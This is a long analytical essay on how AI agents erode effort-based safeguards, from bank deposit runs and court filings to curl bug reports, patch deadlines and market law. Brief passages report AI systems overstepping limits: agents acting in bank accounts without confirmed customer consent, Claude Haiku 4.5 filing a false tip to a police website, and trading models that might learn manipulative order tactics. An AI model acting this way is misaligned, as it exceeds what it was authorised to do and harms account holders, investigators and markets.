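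Barr was describing a possibility. If agents control 10% of the example bank's deposits, they cannot exhaust its liquid assets, however fast they act. To do so on their own, they would need to control at least 20% and withdraw it all at once. Agents probably control far less than that today, since they still make only a small share of payments. A smaller group of agents could still start a run that people then joined, because news of a sudden drop in deposits is alarming. Agents built on the same model might also withdraw at the same time, although experiments on whether trading agents herd have had mixed results.

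Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) mentions a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. The worries listed are cyberattacks, complicated borrowing for AI projects and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow, so the survey provides little evidence about bank runs.

Barr also warned that large banks had already found AI agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts, and that the banks could not confirm the customers had agreed. He called for strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do.

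By then the largest banks had started to restrict agents. International Business Times reports that on 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would limit their access to client accounts because "you don't want rogue agents", and that Citigroup and Bank of America also imposed restrictions that month. The security concern is real. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders told a conference in June that banks' fraud and identity checks were not built for software acting as the customer.

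But shutting out agents also protects banks' cheap deposits. *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported fears that agents would take over retail banking tasks and that banks were not doing enough to stop them. JPMorgan has its own tool, Smart Cash, meant to move clients' money automatically between checking accounts and better-paying brokerage products. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Plans to Beat AI Disruptors at Their Own Game* (2026) predicts that banks will respond with similar services and draw on their existing customer relationships. If they do, customers may stay, but the banks will still have to pay more for deposits.

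### The gap in brokered-deposit law

US law already has rules for deposits that move to whichever bank pays the best rate. A deposit broker places other people's money with banks, often in amounts small enough for insurance to cover in full. In the 1980s, weak banks used brokers to attract insured money by paying high rates, and the deposit insurance fund bore the loss when the banks failed. Congress responded by limiting which banks may accept brokered deposits. A bank with plenty of capital may take them freely, one with adequate capital needs the FDIC's permission, and one with too little may not take them.

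An agent that moves its owner's savings from bank to bank does much of what a deposit broker does, but it is unclear whether the law on brokers covers it. FDIC rules generally treat anyone with authority to move a customer's money to another bank as a broker. However, the law exempts agents whose primary purpose is not placing deposits, and the developer of an assistant that also books restaurants could argue that it qualifies. The developer could also argue that it only supplies a tool and that the customer moves the money.

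Even if the law covers agents, a bank may be unable to comply. Brokers have usually placed money through accounts that banks could recognise. An agent uses the customer's own account, and the bank may see only that the customer has connected the account to an outside service and ordered a transfer. The deals discussed in PYMNTS's *FDIC Proposal Details How Banks Can Pay FinTechs in Deposit Deals* (2026) are easier to supervise because a bank knows which companies it pays.

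Even with a better definition of brokered deposits, the law would still only limit the deposits a weak bank can take in and do nothing to stop money from leaving. It treats brokered deposits as likely to leave and ordinary deposits as likely to stay. When a customer connects an AI agent to an account she has held for 20 years, her ordinary deposit becomes likely to leave too. The bank has done nothing, and its official figures for brokered deposits stay the same.

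### The remaining brakes

Deposit insurance is the most important deterrent to bank runs by households, but it works less well if customers can move money without effort or expense. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a bank will fail and leave an insured customer without her money for a weekend, and that she would pay $50 to avoid this. Avoiding the risk is then worth 50 cents to her, which is too little to justify an hour of paperwork but enough to justify having a free agent move the money. Agents could also strengthen insurance. An agent that spread $1 million across four banks, with $250,000 in each, would keep all of it insured and give its owner much less reason to run. Services that spread large deposits across banks already exist, and agents could make them easier to use.

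Transfer limits slow withdrawals. Many banks cap how much a household can send online each day, and ordinary transfers between US banks often take a day or more. Instant payments let money leave a bank at night or on weekends, but banks can set their own lower limits on those too. A limit that tightens only in a crisis is riskier. US money market funds could once suspend withdrawals when their liquid assets fell below a set level. In March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds nearing that level, much as traders sell ahead of a market halt, and the SEC abolished the arrangement in 2023.

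Identity checks make it harder for an agent to open an account at a new bank, and banks can refuse agents they do not recognise. But customers who already have a second account can move money there themselves. Blocking agents would only return banks to the conditions of March 2023, when customers using phones and computers withdrew a quarter of one bank's deposits in a day.

Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri studied a 2001 run on an Indian bank and found that uninsured depositors were the most likely to withdraw. Customers who had been with the bank longer, or had borrowed from it, were more likely to stay. An AI agent has no such loyalty unless its owner asks it to take the relationship into account.

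Most of these brakes work best on households, whose deposits are largely insured. The depositors who brought down Silicon Valley Bank were companies with large uninsured balances, and companies generally have higher transfer limits and often have accounts at several banks. Phillips, a professor at Georgia State University, points out that agents can handle financial tasks for non-financial companies as well as individuals. Datos Insights warns about corporate treasury systems that move cash automatically. The debate over Muse has concentrated on households, which are the less dangerous depositors. A few hundred finance departments telling their software to avoid any bank in trouble could matter more than millions of households looking for 4% interest.

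Bloomberg's editors urged policymakers in May 2026 to stop debating the risks of fast runs and adopt sensible safeguards. One possibility, which Barr supported in 2024, is to require larger banks to arrange enough central bank credit in advance to cover much of their uninsured deposits. Suppose the example bank has 40 of uninsured deposits and pledges 30 of its loans to the Federal Reserve, which agrees to lend 70 cents on the dollar. That gives the bank 21 of credit on top of its 20 in liquid assets. It could then pay every uninsured depositor even if they all withdrew in the same minute, provided the Federal Reserve lent as fast as the payments went out. A bank with 94 of uninsured deposits would have to pledge about 106 of loans on the same terms, but it has only 88. It would need to hold more liquid assets or rely less on uninsured deposits before trouble started.

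## Courts, public comments and other procedures rationed by effort

The tedium that keeps savers' money in poor accounts also limits how many people sue, complain to a regulator, comment on a proposed rule or report a software bug. A chatbot that drafts the documents removes much of this work, and an agent that also submits them removes most of the rest.

### How effort screens cases

Someone with a claim will usually pursue it if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Let v be what the claim is worth if it succeeds, p the chance of success and c the cost of filing. The person files when

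p·v > c

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model how people decide whether to sue without a lawyer, and treat AI as lowering the cost of drafting. Filing is justified only if the claim is worth at least the cost of filing divided by the chance of winning, so a person with a 10% chance needs a claim five times as valuable as a person with a 50% chance. Requiring effort can therefore improve the average case as well as reduce the number of cases.

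Suppose 1,000 people have strong claims, with a 50% chance of success, and 4,000 have weak ones, with a 10% chance. The claims in each group are spread evenly in value from $0 to $2,500, and everyone values an hour of their time at $20.

| Cost of filing | Strong claims filed | Weak claims filed | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours ($400) | 680 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 hours ($200) | 840 | 800 | 51% |
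| 2 hours ($40) | 968 | 3,360 | 22% |
| 50 cents | 1,000 | 3,992 | 20% |

When filing goes from taking ten hours to costing 50 cents, the caseload triples and the share of strong claims drops from half to a fifth. Most of this change has happened by the time filing takes two hours, so a tool can overwhelm an office without being fully automatic. When filing takes 20 hours, every claim the office receives is strong, but 320 people with strong claims give up.

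The example assumes that people can judge their chances of success. If they can't, the effort of filing keeps out small claims and busy people regardless of merit, and requiring more effort doesn't change the share of strong claims.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

For about two decades, roughly 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, had a party without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share had risen to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number of cases with lawyers did not fall. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, who choose to sue. It was mostly in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing the complaint, with hardly any in patent or securities cases.

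The cases also became busier. By the second quarter of 2025, each case without a lawyer was producing 38% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in its first 180 days than before AI. Courts had nearly twice as many of these cases, so the total number of entries per court rose 158%. Cases with lawyers produced 23% more entries each.

Those figures are only counts, and the role of AI is an inference. Shah and Levy make no causal claim, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time. Zhang and colleagues come somewhat closer to showing causation by using prisoners, who generally have little access to chatbots, as a comparison group. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in cases from outside prison than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for earlier trends.

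Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to other possible causes, including rising household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. The comparison with prisoners can't rule these out, since debt collectors and lenders mostly deal with people outside prison. But economic hardship doesn't easily explain the size of the rise. Georgetown Law says the share without lawyers rose from 10% to 14% after the 2008 recession, whereas Zhang and colleagues put it between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, even that recession had a much smaller effect than whatever began after 2022. AI probably caused a large part of the rise, though nobody has shown how much.

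Software that detects AI writing can only roughly estimate how many court complaints were written with AI. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 200 complaints a year, some of them written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined in Santa Clara County, California. The same researchers found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of a single set of complaints, depending on its settings, so the upward trend is more believable than any particular percentage.

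The new cases were not noticeably weaker on average, although the table predicts they would be. Among cases without lawyers that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with the rest. The AI-drafted group cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the others, and they won no more often. The two results are compatible because, after subtracting the rate before chatbots, only about 14% of freely written complaints showed signs of AI. A gap of 7.5 points in a seventh of cases moves the overall dismissal rate by about one point.

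Many lawsuits filed without lawyers may also have been weak before AI tools arrived. According to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. The difficulty of federal procedure seems to have selected for persistent plaintiffs at least as much as for strong cases.

Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI came disproportionately from first-time filers rather than serial litigants. One plaintiff, a software manager named Zhong who speaks English as a second language, calls AI "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Georgetown Law objects to describing such people as a burden when AI is the only legal help they can afford. Judges still have to read these filings, though the objection to the word is fair.

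So far, federal courts have handled the added cases without taking longer to close them. They have few ways to increase their capacity, because Congress sets the number of judges and interim guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with AI. Opponents also bear some of the costs. A law firm that represents employers counted 49% more employment suits filed by people without lawyers in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). In Canada, British Columbia appeal judge Susan Griffin warned in October 2026 that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*).

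### Public comments and consumer complaints

US agencies must generally invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant points. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Most of the fake comments came from two sources, neither of which needed a language model. A campaign for the repeal, funded by broadband companies, submitted 8.5 million using real people's names without their consent, and a 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted 7.7 million under invented names. The FCC said its decision did not depend on how many comments each side had.

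Crude fake comments are repetitive, so they are easy to group and set aside. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed that filtering out repetition would not work for long. He used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the total the government received. In a test, people trying to tell his comments from human ones did about as well as if they had guessed. He then withdrew his comments.

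In June 2025, the Los Angeles region's air-quality board voted seven to five against rules to phase out gas heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that more than 20,000 opposing comments had come through a company that sells AI-powered advocacy tools. Staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had written nothing. It is unclear how much of the text AI wrote or whether the comments changed any votes. An agency that has to answer arguments can answer 20,000 versions of the same one with a single response. The danger is greater where officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public feeling.

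Filing many complaints can take little effort even without AI. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received about 306,000 complaints in the year to March 2025, up from about 199,000 the year before. Claims companies, which can send near-identical complaints in bulk, brought nearly half. From April 2025 the service charged these companies £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, reduced to £75 if the customer won. Customers who complained for themselves still paid nothing.

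### Bug reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). A small team maintains it, and outsiders report security flaws. The project used to pay $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but that after chatbots arrived this fell to one in 20 or 30, according to LWN, a news site that covers Linux. Reporters could produce a plausible document in a minute, and the team could spend hours finding out that it was nonsense.

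curl stopped paying on 1 February 2026. What followed surprised the maintainers. As daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) summarises it, the volume of reports doubled again, but 15–16% now described real flaws, which is roughly the old rate. The end of the payments may have driven away some of the chancers, but better AI tools probably mattered too. Developers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), his original post.

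By October the curl team was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At the usual rate, that means one or two real flaws to fix each day and eight or so reports to investigate and reject. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months involved AI to some extent, and he rejects the advice in his title because the flaws are often real. So the reports are again of the quality that effort used to ensure, but effort no longer limits their number.

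The maintainers responded by requiring reporters, since 26 October, to post flaws of low or medium severity publicly instead of privately, so that volunteers can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The project also limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time. Curl's disclosure policy asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words, which restores a few minutes of effort.

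Some of the volume is invited. The curl project signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, and on 5 November it received a single email listing 45 reported vulnerabilities. People still have to decide which faults matter, even when the tool is good. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five of the vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs.

### Reviewing twice as much code

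Software companies have a similar bottleneck in code review. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it joins the main code. If writing code takes less effort but reviewing it takes as much as before, either the queue of unreviewed changes grows or the reviews become less thorough.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Within ten months, the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The company's total volume more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

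The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Because there were so many more changes, people still reviewed over twice as many as before, but they often approved them without commenting.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. This is some of the best evidence that review can scale when both producing and checking work take little effort. He and colleagues describe its limits. Reverts miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and some damage may take longer than ten months to appear. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no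 limit on what developers spent on it. It could also trust its own staff to want working code, whereas courts and bug trackers receive submissions from strangers.

Human review has also declined in public software projects, though unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations with AI projects. Throughout the period studied, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. For "fleet operators", the contributors who rely most heavily on automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For AI-assisted changes more generally, the gap in review rates disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight.

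### Practical obscurity

The effort of searching public records also protects people's privacy. Court files, property records and old newspapers may be open to everyone, but for most of their history, researching one person meant visiting several buildings and reading a lot of paper. Lawyers call the resulting privacy practical obscurity. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's compiled criminal record from journalists even though many of the events in such records were already public elsewhere.

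No rule stopped anyone from doing the search. But a person who needed half a day at each courthouse would have taken 50 working days to check 100 of them, and few people were worth that much effort to look up. Online databases removed much of this protection long before chatbots. AI agents can remove more because they can also read the documents, tell apart people with the same name and combine scattered details. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) found that language models could guess traits such as a person's location or income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy, about 240 times as fast as people and at a hundredth of the cost. This is a clear case of institutional mismatch because privacy can disappear even if the records and the rules on who may read them stay the same.

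Making court records hard to search again would also hurt people with good reasons to search them. Shah and Levy, for example, could measure the load on courts only because they could match 46 million docket entries to cases. A more precise answer is to decide which facts need protection and remove those. US federal courts already require filers to cut Social Security numbers to the last four digits, and some states automatically seal certain old convictions. But removing a fact from the court's records doesn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded.

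### Comparing the remedies

When effort no longer filters submissions, an office can charge a fee instead. The example with 5,000 claimants shows which kind of fee works best. The triage tool in the last row passes 95% of strong claims and rejects 90% of weak ones. These rates are assumed, not measured.

| Remedy when filing costs almost nothing | Strong claims heard | Weak claims heard | Share that are strong |
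|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3,992 | 20% |
| $200 fee | 840 | 800 | 51% |
| $222 fee, returned to winners | 911 | 800 | 53% |
| AI triage | 950 | 399 | 70% |

A $200 fee filters claims as well as ten hours of paperwork does, and it also pays for some of the office's work. Refunding the fee to winners filters better, because people with strong claims expect to get it back more often. The Financial Ombudsman Service's charge works partly in this way. But the example gives everyone the same budget, and in reality a fee too small to matter to a company can shut out a poor person with an excellent case. Courts therefore waive fees for people who can't afford them, which weakens the filter. The federal courts' $405 filing fee did not prevent the rise in cases filed by people without lawyers.

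Identity checks work better for public comments than for lawsuits. They would have made most of the fake comments submitted in 2017 much harder to submit, but they don't stop real people from sending genuine complaints that took ten seconds to write. They may also deter people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as employees commenting on a rule that affects their employer.

Per-person limits help when a few people cause most of the volume. curl allows each contributor two open changes, so anyone at the limit must finish one before starting another. The same kind of limit would barely reduce the load on courts, where many AI-drafted complaints come from first-time filers. Per-person limits also depend on identity checks, since an agent can open a second account as easily as the first.

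AI triage has the best results in the table, keeping out 50 people with strong claims compared with 160 for the ten-hour form. Whether real tools are that accurate depends on the task. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* divides faulty legal citations into five types. A database lookup can catch two of them (cases that do not exist and names that do not match the reference). Catching the other three (wrong page numbers, misquotations and real cases that do not support the point) requires access to the opinion, and the last takes legal understanding as well. A single triage tool will also make the same mistake in every similar case, and filers can rewrite their drafts until they pass.

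The 50 people whom the tool wrongly rejects need a way to appeal to a human being, but agents let every rejected claimant write an appeal with almost no effort. If all 3,643 of them appeal, officials must read more than twice as many cases as they did when filing took ten hours. Charging a refundable fee only for appeals would keep the first application free and apply the fee at the stage where people with weak claims are most likely to stop.

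## Patching, disclosure and reporting deadlines

When a software company is slow to fix a security flaw, attackers can use the flaw in the meantime, whereas delay in an overloaded court mostly hurts the people waiting. Rules and customs on flaws and breaches therefore set deadlines, each based on how long the people responsible need to do their work. How well these deadlines protect anyone depends on how quickly attackers work.

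### Whose working time each deadline reflects

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and keeps quiet while the maker writes a fix, called a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days and publishes the details if the maker misses that deadline. If the maker meets it, the team's *90+30 policy* gives users 30 days to install the patch, so a flaw fixed on day 47 becomes public on day 77. Google Project Zero (2019) said it had tried to make its deadlines "ambitious, fair, and realistically achievable", and had seen one company respond 40% faster.

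The 90 days give programmers time to fix the flaw, but keeping it secret during that time helps only if nobody else finds it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that outsiders independently discover about 5.7% of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance of a second discovery within 90 days is 1.4%. If AI tools raised the yearly figure to 50%, the chance would be about 16%, and if outsiders found half within a month, it would be 88%.

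Project Zero sets a shorter deadline of seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Since July 2025 it has also been trialling a policy of announcing within about a week that a flaw exists, without giving details. According to Willis (2025), the trial covers flaws found by Google's AI system Big Sleep. Makers get 90 days for those too, because their own programmers still have to fix them.

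Monthly patching suits the people who install the patches. In 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month so that administrators could plan testing and restarts. Many organisations scheduled their patching around that date, and the payment card industry's rules allow a month for installing critical patches.

Laws on reporting incidents mainly allow for the time investigators and lawyers need:

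| Law | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 72 hours | none |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53, for developers of the most advanced models | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The AI Act's reporting periods match those in EU law on medical devices, where an investigator may have to recover and examine a device. The AI Act's periods have probably been little used so far, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to revise the dates from which duties on high-risk systems apply (Legance, *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus*, 2026). SB 53 has applied since January 2026.

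The GDPR reporting deadline may become longer. The European Commission proposed 24 hours in 2012, the final law allowed 72, and the Commission now wants 96, with a higher threshold for what organisations must report (European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). In October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). No obligation had changed by early November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

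Hickman, a lawyer quoted by the law firm White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make little difference because first reports contain few details. The higher threshold may matter more, because regulators would receive fewer reports of minor breaches.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Google's security researchers found that in 2018 attackers took an average of 63 days to start using a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the average at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average start using a flaw a week before the patch comes out.

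The average can be minus seven days even if attackers first use most flaws after the patch is released. This would happen if, for example, they first used eight flaws ten days after the patch and two flaws 75 days before it. Faster patching would help with the eight, but no patching deadline can protect anyone from the first attacks on the other two, because no patch exists yet when those attacks begin.

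The median is more useful for judging monthly routines. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. Attackers may have started earlier, since officials have to confirm an attack before listing the flaw. Rapid7 sells security products and benefits from alarm, but it also reported the reassuring finding that attackers used only about 0.8% of newly published flaws.

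Organisations patch much more slowly than this. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-facing equipment. Organisations have most reason to fix these flaws quickly, but they fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, and took a median of 32 days.

Suppose patches come out at random times and attacks begin five days later. In 83% of cases, an organisation that installs patches every 30 days will still be exposed when the attacks begin. Installing patches weekly cuts this to 29%, and installing them daily cuts it to zero. Monthly patching made more sense when attackers took 63 days on average. That average had been falling for years before AI agents could do much of this work, so AI is not the only reason for the change.

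### Japan's breach reports in October 2026

Japanese companies must report serious leaks of personal data to the country's Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* shows that reports of unauthorised access rose from 166 in April 2026 to 303 in September. The commission then received 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, five times September's rate. It had received 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

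Some of the 830 reports describe the same incident, because a contractor and its client may both have to report it. The role of AI is also uncertain because the commission's figures do not show how attackers worked, although *Double Trouble* (2026), from the news site Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools.

The commission could still count the reports and publish the totals within weeks. Deciding which ones needed attention first was probably harder. Of the 830 reports, 45 involved more than 100,000 people each, and another 197 didn't give the number of people involved. An official who wanted to start with every breach that was or might be large would have had 242 to look at in 16 days, compared with 74 in all of September. The share of reports with no number rose from 3% in April to 24% in October, perhaps because companies had to report before they understood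 what had happened.

These were preliminary reports, which Japanese companies must normally file within three to five days. Full reports on unauthorised access are due within 60 days, so most of those for early October should arrive by mid-December. The government has promised emergency measures, but part of the problem is inside the companies. Experts cited in News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* blame slow corporate decisions for letting damage spread.

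### Two months to notice a false tip

Under all three laws in the table, the reporting period starts when an organisation learns of the incident, so a company that doesn't notice an incident can go months without missing a deadline.

In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites during evaluations and internal use, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

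SB 53 probably would not have required a report about the tip, since it covers much more serious events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Even if it had applied, Anthropic could have found the tip after two months, reported it 15 days later and still complied. Shortening the 15 days to one would have cut the police's wait from about 75 days to about 60.

For ordinary breaches, too, faster detection would save more time than a shorter reporting deadline. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, found that intruders in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. The GDPR's 72 hours for reporting bring the total to 14 days. Halving the detection time would save five and a half days, while abolishing the 72 hours would save three. Still, it makes sense for the deadline to run from discovery, because a company can't report a breach it doesn't know about. If the deadline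 ran from the incident itself, honest companies would be punished for finding old breaches and might stop looking.

### The move to post-quantum encryption

The encryption that protects payments and web traffic relies on mathematical problems that today's computers cannot solve in any practical time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so governments have been planning a move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different problems. A 2022 US plan ran to 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). In June 2026, the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) required federal agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for signing data by the end of 2031.

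That schedule was based on the expected arrival of quantum computers and the time agencies need to replace old systems. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a different threat. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They brought their own migrations forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. That is about three and a half years before the federal deadline for key exchange systems.

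The official deadlines have not changed since then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still wants organisations to finish their most urgent work by 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. The two companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that the NCSC has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use. Outsiders cannot judge whether 2030 is too late, because the companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. The best public evidence is that both companies know the weaknesses and decided not to wait. But their systems are modern and easier to change than a government's old equipment.

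Delay is costly because attackers can collect encrypted data now and read it later. If data must stay secret for x years and the move takes y years, the old encryption has to hold for

x + y years

The cryptographer Michele Mosca popularised this rule. Medical records might need 20 years of secrecy. An agency that finishes replacing its old encryption at the end of 2030 needs that encryption to protect them for about 24 years, while one that finishes in mid-2027 needs about 20.5. For a message that matters for only a week, the period falls from about four years to about six months. Finishing earlier therefore helps most with short-lived secrets, and much less with records that someone may already have copied.

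The custom of publishing a flaw's details after 90 days does not suit a flaw in mathematics that the whole internet uses, because no single company can patch it. The details would come out long before most organisations had finished moving to a replacement.

Moving quickly also has risks. Days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematical case for two of the new standards. According to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, the company found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. In its advice that week, the US National Security Agency stressed being able to replace encryption easily, which helps if an algorithm fails. The NCSC told most users to take "a measured approach".

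### The case against simply going faster

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. An industry letter of August 2026, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, though its signatories also expected attacks to become more frequent and more complex. AI can make the programming much faster. But as curl's maintainers found, people still have to decide which reports matter, and users have to install the finished patch before it protects them. If AI cut the time to write a patch from 90 days to five, an organisation that took 32 days to install it after publication would still be exposed for all of that time.

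The NCSC said in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). This is good evidence that defence can work, but weaker evidence that present habits are adequate, because good practice includes prompt patching. Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the NCSC backs, gives organisations 14 days to fix serious flaws, less than half of Verizon's median. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

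Patches can also break things, so testing them is worth some delay. Let q be the chance that an untested patch causes an outage costing C, and let a be the daily chance of an attack costing L while the flaw is open. If testing catches every bad patch, it is worth spending up to this many days on it:

q·C / (a·L)

Suppose 2% of patches cause a $100,000 outage, and an attack would cost $2 million. If the daily chance of an attack is one in 10,000, it is worth testing a patch for up to ten days, but that limit falls to one day if attackers become ten times as active.

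In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but the computers had already installed it automatically. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* warns that defences that each protect one institution can together spread disruption across many, much as trading firms' automatic stops did in 2010. Releasing updates in stages reduces this risk and adds little delay. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those computers and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed.

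## Laws that look for a human decision

Like the deadlines for reporting breaches, many older areas of law depend on what someone knew, intended or agreed at a particular moment:

| Area of law | What a court has to establish | At what moment |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen | When they acted |
| Contract, where one side made a mistake | The other side knew of the mistake | When the contract formed |
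| Market manipulation by spoofing | The trader intended to cancel the order | When they placed it |
| Price fixing | Competitors agreed on prices | Before or while they charged them |

When an AI agent places an order or sets a price, there may be no person who knew about the act or intended it. Navinder Sarao had his trading program modified for spoofing, so prosecutors had evidence of what he intended. A system that learns by trial and error might learn that placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, without anyone wanting it to. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, quotes a Bank of England warning that trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then help to cause them.

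EU law on market abuse avoids part of this problem because it also covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, whatever the trader intended, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason. A rule about effects is harder on honest traders, who also cancel many orders, but it still applies when a machine chose the tactic.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

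The best-known judgment on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and offers on Quoine's exchange dwindled.

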